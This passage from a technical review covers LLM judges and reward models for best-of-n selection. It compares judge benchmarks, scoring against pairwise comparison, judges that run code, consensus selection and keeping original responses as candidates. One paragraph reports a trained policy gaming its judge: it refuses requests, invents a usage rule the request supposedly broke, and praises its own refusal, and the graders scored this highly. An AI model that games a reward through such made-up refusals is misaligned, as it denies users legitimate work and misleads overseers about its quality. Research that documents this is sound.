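| Choice made by | Helpfulness | Approximate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 31% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 31% |
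| Best reward model tested | 0.113 | 26% |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 | 24% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 19% |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 17% |
| Always the greedy response | 0 | 16% |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 | 15% |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 10% |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 7% |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 4% |
| Random choice | −0.193 | 0% |

Every judge beat random choice, but four of the ten did worse than always keeping the greedy response, even though that response was among their options. The best 70-billion-parameter judges captured almost twice as much of the possible gain as the greedy response did, but still less than a third of it. The best of the three conventional reward models, none larger than 27 billion parameters, outperformed one of the 70-billion-parameter LLM judges.

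### Which tasks can judges handle?

Results differed widely between tasks. Most judges helped somewhat in math and more in instruction following, but in programming their choices were mostly worse than the greedy response. Fine-tuning for judging may have contributed to this pattern. When Zhou and colleagues prompted the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B to judge, its choices were about as good as the greedy responses overall. Fine-tuned judges of similar size did much better than this model in instruction following and somewhat better in math, but worse in programming. The researchers suggest that judge training has concentrated on instruction following. Correct programs are also hard to recognize without running them, since a single wrong character may be the only fault.

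Even the result for instruction following needs caution, because it combines two very different benchmarks. Using judges to choose responses improved scores on AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 Turbo grades, but not on IFEval, which a program grades. The judges may have learned the same preferences as GPT-4 Turbo without learning to detect when a response breaks an instruction. Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 attempts to revise answers using judges' written criticism, and found that judges gave high marks to wrong answers that were easy to follow and criticized minor points of style in correct ones.

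In math, judges were more helpful the larger they were relative to the policy, the model that wrote the candidates. Judges about a tenth of the policy's size, such as an 8-billion-parameter judge for a 70-billion-parameter policy, had negative helpfulness on average. For instruction following, helpfulness was positive at every ratio. For programming, it was negative at every ratio, even with larger judges. A developer who uses a small judge of this kind to save money when training a large policy on math therefore can't expect it to choose well.

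On math problems, an alternative to using a judge is majority voting, in which a program extracts the final answer from each candidate and picks the most common one. Zhou and colleagues found no judge that reliably did better. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, only SFR-Judge 70B and Skywork-Critic 70B clearly beat voting, and only for relatively weak models. On the harder MATH problems, only SFR-Judge 70B did so, for small and medium-sized models. Voting works only if responses contain a short final answer that can match others, so it can't choose among, for example, four explanations of how to sleep better.

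### Why did benchmarks miss this?

Developers choosing a judge in 2024 often relied on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. The top judges picked the better response in more than 95% of pairs. Skywork-Critic 70B scored only about four points higher than the 8-billion-parameter version on RewardBench, but its helpfulness on JETTS was 0.177, compared with 0.039 for the smaller version.

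Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the responses. RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can often find the better one from its formatting or style. Responses from one model share a style, so the judge has to check the reasoning or the facts. Small judges seem to rely more on formatting and style. This fits Landesberg's result with the unhelpful responses and supports the explanation suggested earlier for why Llama 3.1 405B did almost as well as GPT-4o at labeling Tülu 3's preference data.

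### Scores or comparisons

If many candidates tie when a judge scores them one at a time, asking it to compare them directly might reveal preferences that don't show up in the scores. Landesberg first tested this on 7,000 pairs of responses. Scoring produced ties in 59.8% of pairs, and direct comparison in 3.9%. Recovery rose from 21.1% with scoring to 61.2% with comparison. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied although the labels differed. Comparison gave a preference for nearly all of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy was 66% when the labels were close and 94% when they were far apart.

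This seems to be strong evidence for comparing responses rather than scoring them, though the change of format may not explain all of the gain. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with an unhelpful response. If GPT-4.1-nano wrote the original scores, some of the gain could also come from replacing a small model with GPT-5, a better judge, and the labels used to test both may be GPT-5's own.

Landesberg then tested the choice a developer would face in practice, using four candidates per prompt and the same judge for both formats, and counted the tokens used.

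| Judge | Prompts | Recovery from scores | Recovery from all six comparisons | Tokens, scores | Tokens, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 199,087 | 478,549 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 180,389 | 370,950 |

Comparison cost at least twice as much as scoring and produced worse choices. When limited to four comparisons per prompt, it cost the same as scoring and gave 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 73.2% for GPT-5. With so few prompts, the differences could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of the large gain seen in the first test.

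Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, with comparison of every pair beating scoring on seven of their eight datasets. Their scale probably explains part of the disagreement, because their judges gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5. Judges often gave several of the ten candidates a 4 or 5, and the most lenient gave all ten the same high score. The outcome could range from very poor to nearly perfect depending on how the ties broke. Landesberg's judges used about 20 values on a scale from 0 to 100, so scoring worked better there. The two studies suggest that comparison helps when a judge can't use a fine scale, but may not be worth the extra computation when it can.

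Averaging repeated scores is another way to break ties. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each response five times. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the new rankings were evidently no better than picking at random among the tied responses. In a test on 300 prompts, asking the judge to reason before scoring lowered accuracy from 39% to 35%.

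### Can a judge tell when it's wrong?

A weak judge would be less of a problem if the developer could identify its bad choices and leave those prompts out of the training set. In Landesberg's main test, the obvious signal, the gap between the judge's two highest scores, was almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how far the judge's choice fell short of the best candidate. Judges were right slightly more often when the gap was large, but their mistakes on those prompts tended to be larger.

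Landesberg got better results by having the judge give a 95% confidence interval with each score. The interval's width had a correlation of 0.26 with the possible improvement. He then simulated correcting the judge's choice on a quarter of the prompts. Selecting the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26% of the benefit of selecting the best possible quarter, compared with 5% for selecting those with the smallest gaps. The intervals were too narrow, containing the label only 74% of the time, but their width still helped somewhat to identify where the judge was likely to be badly wrong.

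### Longer work

Most of this evidence concerns single, fairly short answers. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for sources over many steps and then write a long report. They had a language model insert one error into each record of this work, such as an invented finding, a search that ignores part of the question, or a citation that doesn't support its claim. Human annotators checked that the error was present and the rest was intact. This produced 472 pairs, and a judge succeeded if it scored the original higher than the damaged version.

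None of the 14 judges did this reliably. The best success rates were 45.7% for errors in reasoning, 54.5% for errors in using tools and 47.5% for errors in the final report. Ties count as failures, so a judge can score below 50% without preferring the damaged version. More often, it may have missed a single bad step in a long record. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the relevant step separately, its success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. But in best-of-n selection, nobody knows in advance which step is relevant.

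The researchers then had judges choose the original from a set that also contained four to seven damaged versions. Accuracy fell, most sharply when the judges compared records of the whole process and less when they compared final reports. Some decline is inevitable, because the original has to beat every alternative. If it beat each of four alternatives half the time and the results were independent, it would beat all four only 6% of the time. The results aren't independent, because the original's score is the same in every comparison, so the real drop should be smaller. The measure is stricter than training requires, since a developer still benefits from picking the second-best of eight. But accuracy on pairs overstates how often a judge will find the best candidate, and it does so more as the candidates become longer or more numerous.

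### Judges that run code

The judges in JETTS had to assess math and programs by reading them. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges to write and run short programs as part of an assessment. Their TIR-Judge models have 4 and 8 billion parameters and are based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Training used about 26,000 examples, each with a known better response. A judge received full reward only if it picked that response, followed the required format and made no errors in its code.

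An example from the TIR-Judge paper shows the kind of mistake that running code prevents. The prompt asks for a letter to a friend, entirely in capitals, with the letter O appearing at least 40 times. Response A meets both conditions, but Response B has some lowercase letters. The ordinary Qwen3 8B counted 23 Os in A and 20 in B, judged that both had failed, and chose B. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, counted 58 in A and 60 in B, detected the lowercase letters, and chose A.

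Access to code made little difference without training. On pairs of objectively correct and incorrect responses, Qwen3 8B picked the correct one 65.5% of the time by reading alone and 65.7% when it could run code. After training, the 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge reached 75.7%. That matched RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons only in words, and was far above GPT-4o's 57.6%.

RewardBench 2 is closer to best-of-n, since the judge has to pick one good response from a list.

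| Judge | Instructions | Math | Facts | Safety | Average of five subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 82.7 | 89.5 | 76.5 |
| TIR-Judge 8B | 45.6 | 84.1 | 64.8 | 82.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.7 | 65.2 | 82.9 | 87.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 86.2 | 64.9 |

TIR-Judge beat Claude Opus 4 on math and precise instructions, where a program can count or calculate. It was 18 points behind on facts, which code can't check and a small model is less likely to know. In an experiment with the same training data, judges trained without code did slightly better on ordinary chat and safety than judges trained with it. A developer whose prompts resemble the sleep question would therefore gain little from code execution.

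Xu and colleagues also used TIR-Judge for best-of-n selection on competition math, programming and IFEval. On average, it did better than both majority voting and RRM, another trained judge, and it led RRM by 3.9 to 6.7 points on the math competitions and programming. This is progress, because judges in JETTS had mostly failed at programming and rarely beaten majority voting. But on these tasks, a developer who has the correct answers or a set of tests could use a verifier instead of a judge.

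### Open judges since Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues remarked that publicly available judges could struggle to pick the best candidate, and the evidence from that time supports them. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released about two weeks after the Tülu 3 report, recovered 18.6% of the possible gain in Landesberg's test. Most of the open judges in JETTS recovered less than 20%, and several would have made results worse by replacing a decent default. This could help explain why a team would be disappointed after letting such a judge replace responses from GPT-4o.

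The remark is now dated as a claim about public models. By late 2025, an open judge with 8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4o, which the Tülu 3 team had used as the judge for its preference data. In tests by Wang and colleagues in May 2026, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was the best judge at finding errors in reasoning, at 45.7%, and came within a point of the best closed model on final reports. It was much weaker on tool use, at 27.3% against 54.5%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from the period of Tülu 3, scored 0% on reasoning, 2.3% on tool use and 9.5% on reports. The choice of open model now matters a great deal, and being open is no longer the main handicap.

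Judges' difficulty in choosing among similar responses has persisted more than the gap between open and closed models, and it affected closed judges too. The 24-prompt pilot shows how little direct evidence exists for the case that matters most in training, which is choosing among many samples from one policy on open-ended prompts. The strongest models of late 2026 are considerably better than any judge in these studies, so recovery may now be higher than the figures here, but benchmark scores on mixed responses can't show whether it is.

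A developer can measure recovery directly by sampling candidates from the policy for a few hundred prompts and having people, or a much stronger and unrelated model, label them. Going by the spread in Landesberg's data, 500 prompts would give a margin of error of about seven points, and 200 would give about eleven. He suggests that choosing the best of four becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of around 0.4. That threshold comes from chat prompts and ignores the cost of generating the candidates, so a developer with expensive candidates, or with good responses already in the dataset, should require a higher correlation.

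## Does a better choice make a better-trained model?

A judge with high recovery should pick better training examples, but it is only worth using if the trained model improves too. The cleanest test is to keep the prompts and candidates the same, pick the winners in different ways, and train a separate model on each selection. Few researchers have done this, because each judge or rule needs its own full training run.

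### Same candidates, two ways of choosing

In *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 prompts from LIMA, a small dataset known for its quality, and 10,000 from Tülu 3's SFT data. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B each answered every prompt, and GPT-4o chose among the four answers by two procedures. In the plain procedure, it compared every pair of answers. In the improved one, it first compared both members of a pair with the other two answers, then reread the resulting critiques before deciding between the pair.

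The critiques can draw attention to faults that a direct comparison misses. In one example, a response classified a tweet's sentiment correctly but supported its answer by quoting words that weren't in the tweet. The judge praised this explanation when it compared the response directly with another, but chose the other one after reading a critique that mentioned the invented words. On five benchmarks of response pairs, supplying 16 such critiques raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 73.6% to 80.3%. With only four candidates, the training experiment had at most four critiques for each pair, so accuracy probably improved less there.

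The researchers then fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on each selection, and on one random answer per prompt as a control. AlpacaEval 2 compares each model's answers with GPT-4's instead of an older model's. The paper gives two win rates for each model, the first of which is shown in the table.

| Model and prompts | MT-Bench: random | Plain | Improved | AlpacaEval 2: random | Plain | Improved |
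|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1,000 from LIMA | 4.33 | 4.28 | 4.53 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 from Tülu 3 | 7.51 | 7.56 | 7.63 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen, 1,000 from LIMA | 8.06 | 7.91 | 8.63 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, 10,000 from Tülu 3 | 8.36 | 8.46 | 8.41 | 21.4% | 22.7% | 23.8% |

With 1,000 prompts, plain selection did no better than random choice. With 10,000, it raised Llama's AlpacaEval win rate by seven points and Qwen's by 1.3. The improved procedure added 2.3 points for Llama and 1.1 for Qwen. It beat the plain procedure in seven of the eight comparisons, which suggests a real advantage, but most of the individual differences are too small to trust. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of up to 1.4 points, not counting variation between training runs. Only Llama's seven-point gain from plain selection is clearly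 larger than that.

GPT-4o also judged a pool that included its own answers. If it favored them, some of the gain may have come from training the models to write like GPT-4o, a style that AlpacaEval's judge, another OpenAI model, may also favor. Neither trained model wrote any of the candidates, so the experiment is closer to Tülu 3's preference pipeline than to training a policy on its own best responses.

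### A weak judge used by consensus

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, did train models on their own responses. They used the same judge throughout, Prometheus-2 7B, and changed the question they asked it. This small public model recovered only about 7% of the possible gain in the JETTS tests.

In ordinary best-of-n selection, Prometheus graded each candidate alone from 1 to 5. In the alternative, minimum Bayes risk selection, it graded each candidate against every other candidate, treating the other one as a reference answer. With u(y_i, y_j) as the grade for candidate y_i when y_j is the reference, the score of y_i is

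(1 / (n − 1)) · Σ u(y_i, y_j), summed over all j ≠ i.

The winner is the candidate that the judge rates as agreeing best with the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest this might help because judges are more accurate when they have a reference answer, even an imperfect one, and because averaging many grades reduces the effect of any single mistake. Averaging also turns whole-number grades into a finer scale, which should break many of the ties that weaken pointwise judging.

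The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and 13B on 3,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and then ran three rounds of DPO. In each round, the latest model wrote 12 candidates for each of 3,000 new prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates formed a preference pair. GPT-4o graded the results, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2: 7B | AlpacaEval 2: 13B | MT-Bench: 7B | MT-Bench: 13B |
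|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.2% | 8.2% | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model, consensus choice for every answer | 10.0% | 13.6% | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,000 UltraChat responses | 6.4% | 9.4% | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| Three rounds of DPO, ordinary best-of-n | 6.4% | 12.8% | 5.88 | 6.56 |
| Three rounds of DPO, consensus | 8.9% | 15.3% | 6.14 | 6.75 |

The consensus rule produced the better model in all four columns, with the same judge, starting model and number of candidates. It was also better at answer time, raising the AlpacaEval win rate across five Llama chat models by an average of 3.6 points over ordinary decoding, compared with 1.7 for best-of-n. So here the advantage in selection carried over to the trained model.

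The table also shows something rarely measured, which is how much of the benefit of selection a model keeps when it goes back to writing a single answer. Choosing by consensus among 30 candidates for every question raised the 7B model's win rate by 4.8 points. After three rounds of training, the model kept about three-quarters of that gain without a judge, and the 13B model without a judge did better than its starting version had with a judge. One round of training was not enough to achieve this, as it brought the win rates to only 5.7% for the 7B model and 10.8% for the 13B model.

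The training method mattered as much as the selection rule. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on only the consensus winners, its AlpacaEval score reached 6.5% after three rounds, a gain about a quarter as large as the one from selecting at answer time. Its MT-Bench score hardly changed. *RS-DPO* had already found the same weakness in winner-only training on one of its two datasets. A developer who improves the judge but trains only on the winners may therefore gain little from the better judge.

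Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the judge in the consensus rule with ROUGE, which counts shared words. This raised AlpacaEval win rates by 1.3 points at answer time, but training on the pairs chosen this way brought no substantial gain, and the models got worse in the third round. A small advantage at answer time can evidently disappear in training. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Prometheus were equally good judges at answer time, and training with them gave nearly equal gains. A Llama 3 8B model improved from 6.70 on MT-Bench to 7.52 with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the judge and to 7.55 with Prometheus.

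None of these judges agreed closely with GPT-4o on which candidate was better. Among responses to the same MT-Bench question, the rank correlation between consensus scores and GPT-4o's grades averaged 0.12 for Prometheus and 0.14 for the best judge, Llama 3 70B. In the normal model, if a judge with a correlation of 0.12 paired the candidates it scored best and worst out of 12, it would put the better response first in only about 61% of pairs. The real share was probably higher, since GPT-4o's own grades are noisy. The models still improved on data that must have contained many wrong labels, which fits the idea that a judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out in training.

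However, choosing among 12 candidates by consensus takes 132 gradings instead of 12, and a good reward model may make the extra gradings unnecessary. At answer time, ordinary best-of-n with Starling-RM, a reward model similar in size to Prometheus, improved MT-Bench scores by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.28 for consensus with Prometheus. Starling-RM gives continuous scores, so it can separate candidates that Prometheus would score equally.

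### When the candidates differ too little

A better judge can't help much if there are no better responses to choose. Training doesn't make up for this either. Pan and colleagues point out that DPO has no direct way to make excellent responses more probable if they are missing from its preference pairs.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, measured how much candidates differed in an unusual setting. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict the next product in an Amazon customer's history after writing out some reasoning. For each history, GPT-5.4 wrote five candidate pieces of reasoning. A separate model scored each one by how much it helped to predict the product that really came next,

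log p(product | history, reasoning) − log p(product | history).

A positive score means the reasoning made the right product more likely. The researchers fine-tuned on the reasoning they selected, then applied the same reinforcement learning to every version. The table shows the results for video games. The ranking score, NDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right product appears nearer the top of the first ten.

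| Reasoning kept for training | Right product ranked first | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Only one sampled | 2.5% | 0.057 |
| Random choice from five | 2.4% | 0.059 |
| First of five with a positive score | 2.5% | 0.059 |
| Best of three, if positive | 2.8% | 0.061 |
| Best of five, if positive | 4.4% | 0.075 |

Requiring a positive score had little effect because 94% of the candidates already had one. The requirement removed only 2% to 3% of the histories across the three product categories the researchers studied. Picking the highest-scoring candidate raised the ranking score by 27% over random choice, and the difference remained after a full stage of reinforcement learning. A developer with a similar judge can't replace ranking with a minimum score that nearly every candidate passes.

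The jump from three candidates to five is suspiciously large, though. If scores are roughly normally distributed, picking the best of three should give about 73% of the gain in score that picking the best of five does. Here it gave only a quarter of the improvement in the ranking score. Each setting has only one reported result, so part of the jump may be luck in the reinforcement learning.

For video games, the best of five candidates made the right product 75% more likely than an average candidate did. The figure was 63% for industrial supplies and 54% for office products. Office products also had the most histories that already made the next purchase almost certain, where reasoning could add little. Zhu and colleagues conclude that best-of-n helps less where the candidates' scores are closer together. This agrees with the formula in which the gain is proportional to the spread of scores,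 σ, but they compared the selection rules only on video games. Their complete system beat the strongest earlier one by 32.5% in video games, 7.5% in office products and 6.5% in industrial supplies. Those figures include the effect of reinforcement learning, and the improvement was larger in office products than in industrial supplies even though the spread was smaller.

A developer could check the spread of scores before paying for training, but the spread is informative only if the scores are reliable. This judge had the correct answer, which was the product that came next. A judge of open-ended answers has no correct answer to compare against, so its scores may be widely spread just because they are noisy.

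### Does a higher benchmark score help?

A developer who can't afford to train a model with every available judge needs a cheaper way to choose a judge. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) examined whether their benchmark could guide that choice. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of which are unpublished questions from real users.

In the first experiment, 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from the Tülu 3 8B SFT model on seven standard tests. A reward model's average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its choices. A high correlation was easier to reach because the reward models ranged from poor to excellent, so the benchmark is probably less reliable for comparing two good ones. Scores on the benchmark's math questions were good predictors of how well a reward model chose responses in math and programming, but results on IFEval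 were harder to predict.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy with PPO. The policy started at an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and the published DPO version of Tülu 3 8B reaches 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all took the policy to about the level of the DPO version, so a better reward model made no visible difference within that range. The Tülu 3 team's comparison of five LLM judges had a similar outcome. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each setup, so their results wouldn't show whether some reward models caused the policy to collapse later in training.

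The plateau held only when the reward model and the policy were closely related. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct rather than on a Tülu model often failed to improve the policy, despite high benchmark scores. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt performance, though less. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model and apply it to their own policy rather than download the reward model itself.

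This warning may apply less to best-of-n rejection sampling. The unrelated reward models still chose well among 16 fixed responses. In PPO, the policy keeps moving toward whatever the reward model overrates, while a single round of selection can only pick from responses the starting policy already produces. But Malik and colleagues didn't train a model on the selected responses to test this.

### Judge quality and training in 2026

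Two studies from 2026 varied the judge and kept the rest of the training fixed. Both used reinforcement learning, so they are indirect evidence about rejection sampling, but they show that a judge's accuracy can be only loosely related to its usefulness.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained two policies with fewer than 2 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a list of criteria, and the reward depended on how many the judge considered met. The judge was either Qwen2.5 3B or the much stronger GPT-OSS-20B, and the researchers also varied the form of its verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over both policies and four tests.

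| Form of the verdict on each criterion | Qwen2.5 3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Critique, then a score from 0 to 10 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| True or false only | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| True or false, then critique | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| All criteria in one call | 32.9 | 34.8 |

The stronger judge's advantage was at most two points, and it disappeared when the verdict came before the critique. The researchers suggest that writing an inaccurate critique first can lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict. The standard deviation across repeated runs was mostly between 0.2 and 2 points on a single test, so a developer who compared the judges on one test with one run each could easily have picked the wrong one.

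More accurate verdicts didn't always lead to better training. GPT-OSS-20B judged less accurately on a ten-point scale than with true-or-false verdicts in all four settings where the researchers checked it against a panel of stronger models. But policies trained with the ten-point scores were better in seven of eight comparisons. The scores produced fewer ties, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses that all get the same reward. Ties weaken best-of-n too, so finer scores might help there even if they are somewhat less accurate.

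The policies may have learned too little for the judge to matter. In another of the study's experiments, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 26.4 on medical questions and 36.5 on scientific ones. The trained versions scored between 23.9 and 28.5 on medical questions and between 30.2 and 34.9 on scientific ones. If the researchers measured both in the same way, training helped little in medicine and lowered scores in science, whichever judge they used. Using the judges to select a response at answer time worked much better. Their choices beat a single response by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40, although the judges, like the final grader, had criteria written for each question.

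In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale treated GPT-OSS-120B's grades as the truth and fine-tuned Qwen3 judges to imitate them. Some judges reasoned before giving a grade and others gave it immediately. Fine-tuning greatly narrowed the gap between the two types in how well they agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of responses, but they still trained very different policies. Under the judges that didn't reason, the policy's reward kept rising while its grades from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Even a 14-billion-parameter judge of this type failed, whereas a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned produced a policy with very high grades.

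But the successful policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, was cheating. It had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage rule that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment praising the refusal. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly rated these answers highly, and so did GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 90% of creative writing prompts. A judge choosing among a dozen responses from the original Llama model would rarely see such an answer, because that model hadn't yet learned to write it. But in repeated rounds of best-of-n, training on one such answer that was sampled by chance and selected could be enough to start teaching the model to produce more.

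## Why keep the original response among the candidates?

In the usual recipe, which Lambert describes, the judge ranks only newly written responses. If the prompts come from an existing dataset, the developer discards all of its original responses, even the excellent ones. The Tülu 3 team found that rejection sampling worked much better when the judge could also choose the original response. The most likely reason is that many of the originals were better than anything the policy could write, but the team published too little to rule out other explanations.

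### What a developer loses by discarding it

An original response written by a person or a stronger model can contain facts and methods that the policy hasn't learned and so can't produce in its own candidates. If the policy was trained earlier on the same dataset, its candidates are also partly imitations of the originals. Replacing an original with one of them then means training on a partial copy that adds the policy's mistakes.

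Discarding the original response does the most harm on hard prompts. If the policy answers a question correctly only 2% of the time, four new candidates will usually all be wrong, so even a perfect judge will have to pick a wrong answer. If the original is correct, including it gives the judge a correct answer to pick. On easy prompts, discarding the original matters little because most of the policy's answers are right.

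This argument depends on the originals being better than the policy's responses, which the human-written answers for Llama 2 often weren't.

### How good must the judge be to replace it?

The normal model from earlier can show how large the loss might be. Let δ be the original's lead over the policy's average response, measured in units of σ, the within-prompt spread in quality. Choosing the best of n new responses gains ρ·m_n, so replacing every original improves the dataset only if

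ρ · m_n > δ.

Suppose δ = 0.5, the policy writes four candidates, and the judge's within-prompt correlation is 0.27. Selection gains 0.28σ, which leaves the new dataset 0.22σ worse than the old one. To break even, the developer would need a judge with a correlation of about 0.49, or about 20 candidates per prompt with the same judge.

The better the originals are, the harder it is for selection among new responses to match them. If the originals are 1σ better than the average new response, making up the difference requires a correlation of 0.97 with four candidates to choose from, or 0.57 with sixteen. At 1.5σ, even a perfect judge can't make up the difference with four candidates.

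### Letting the original compete

If the original is among the candidates, a perfect judge can never make the dataset worse, because it replaces an original only with something better. A judge that picks at random still does harm if new responses are worse than the original by δ on average. With n new candidates, it keeps the original with probability 1/(n + 1), so including the original reduces the expected loss only from δ to δ·n/(n + 1), or by a fifth when n = 4.

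The table extends the illustration to four judges and four selection rules. It shows the average quality of the selected response relative to the original, in units of σ, with four new candidates and δ = 0.5. The calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the original and the new responses and has no bias for or against the original. Margins are in standard deviations of the judge's scores for new responses.

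| Rule | Random judge | ρ = 0.27 | ρ = 0.70 | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose among new responses only | −0.50 | −0.22 | +0.22 | +0.53 |
| Let the original compete | −0.40 | −0.14 | +0.27 | +0.61 |
| Replace it only if a new response leads by 1 | −0.25 | −0.06 | +0.21 | +0.35 |
| Replace it only if a new response leads by 2 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.08 | +0.06 |

Including the original helps with every judge, but the dataset still gets worse with the weak one. In this example, the original is the best of the five responses on 23% of prompts, and the weak judge also picks it on 23% of prompts. These are often different prompts, so the share of originals a judge keeps is a poor measure of whether it keeps the right ones. Some judges in JETTS did similar harm by passing over the greedy response.

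### Making replacement harder

Requiring a margin protects the dataset from a weak judge. With ρ = 0.27, a margin of two standard deviations almost eliminates the loss, mainly because the judge then replaces only 18% of the originals. Even the best possible rule for this judge would gain only about 0.01σ in the example, which would hardly justify generating four responses to every prompt. With the better judge, the same margin gives up most of the benefit. A developer should therefore set the margin according to the judge's measured accuracy.

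A margin can also offset a consistent bias in the judge. If the judge overrates the policy's responses by half a point relative to responses from other sources, a half-point margin cancels the error on average. When a judge grades in whole numbers, keeping the original whenever it ties for first place is a simple precaution, because breaking ties at random would replace many originals for no reason.

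Another option is to require evidence for a replacement. *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. A 3-billion-parameter policy wrote four answers to each question, and the most common one was the default. The judge, DeepSeek-R1 7B, could replace the default only if its preferred answer appeared word for word in the documents and the default didn't. If neither appeared, a separately derived answer replaced the default, provided that answer was in the documents word for word.

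The researchers fixed the rule in advance and then tested it on 30 new questions.

| Choice made by | Exactly right | p-value against the restricted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted judge | 10.0% | 0.0625 |
| First candidate | 13.3% | 0.125 |
| Most common answer | 20.0% | 0.500 |
| Restricted judge | 26.7% | |

The unrestricted judge got one fewer question right than taking the first candidate every time, and none of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The restricted rule replaced the default answer on eight questions, four times with the separately derived answer, so part of the improvement came from having an extra answer to choose from. On a larger set of 300 questions, the unrestricted judge scored 15.7%, about the same as the most common answer, and the restricted rule scored 17.3%. The judge was therefore probably close to useless rather than harmful, and restricting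 it helped modestly.

The study measured the quality of selected answers but didn't train a model on them. Its default was also the policy's most common answer. An original response from a stronger source would be a better default, so replacing it without justification would do more harm. A comparable test is hard to find for open-ended answers, because no passage in a document can confirm that one explanation of how to improve sleep is better than another.

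### Original text as a candidate during pretraining

The nearest published test of including originals comes from pretraining. In *Self-Improving Pretraining*, Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2026) continued training a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They split documents into an opening, used as the prompt, and the next 128 tokens, used as the original response. The model wrote up to 16 continuations, and in some versions a second model also rewrote the original to make it safer. A judge then ranked the candidates, and the model trained on the result before writing the next batch.

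In the experiment below, the researchers wanted the model to write safely even after an unsafe opening, so they trained it on documents chosen for their unsafe content. The judge was a Llama 3.1 8B model they had trained for the task. They used GPT-OSS-120B to measure how often the trained model's continuation beat the starting model's on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 unsafe openings, and to grade safety.

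| Candidates | Training | Win rate, ordinary | Win rate, unsafe | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 new | DPO, best against worst | 71.1% | 72.0% | 88.9 |
| 16 new and the original | DPO, best against worst | 73.6% | 77.7% | 91.1 |
| 16 new, the original and a rewrite | DPO, best against worst | 72.5% | 75.4% | 88.9 |
| One new and a rewrite | Winner only | 49.0% | 51.8% | 85.0 |
| One new, a rewrite and the original | Winner only | 50.1% | 51.1% | 84.6 |
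| One new, no judge | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.0% | 0.2% | 99.5 |

Adding the original response to 16 new continuations improved all three measures, although the average on general benchmarks fell slightly, from 49.7 to 49.1. The 5.7-point gain on unsafe openings is hard to explain by the choice of test openings, but the 2.5-point gain on ordinary openings could be chance. Each row appears to come from a single training run.

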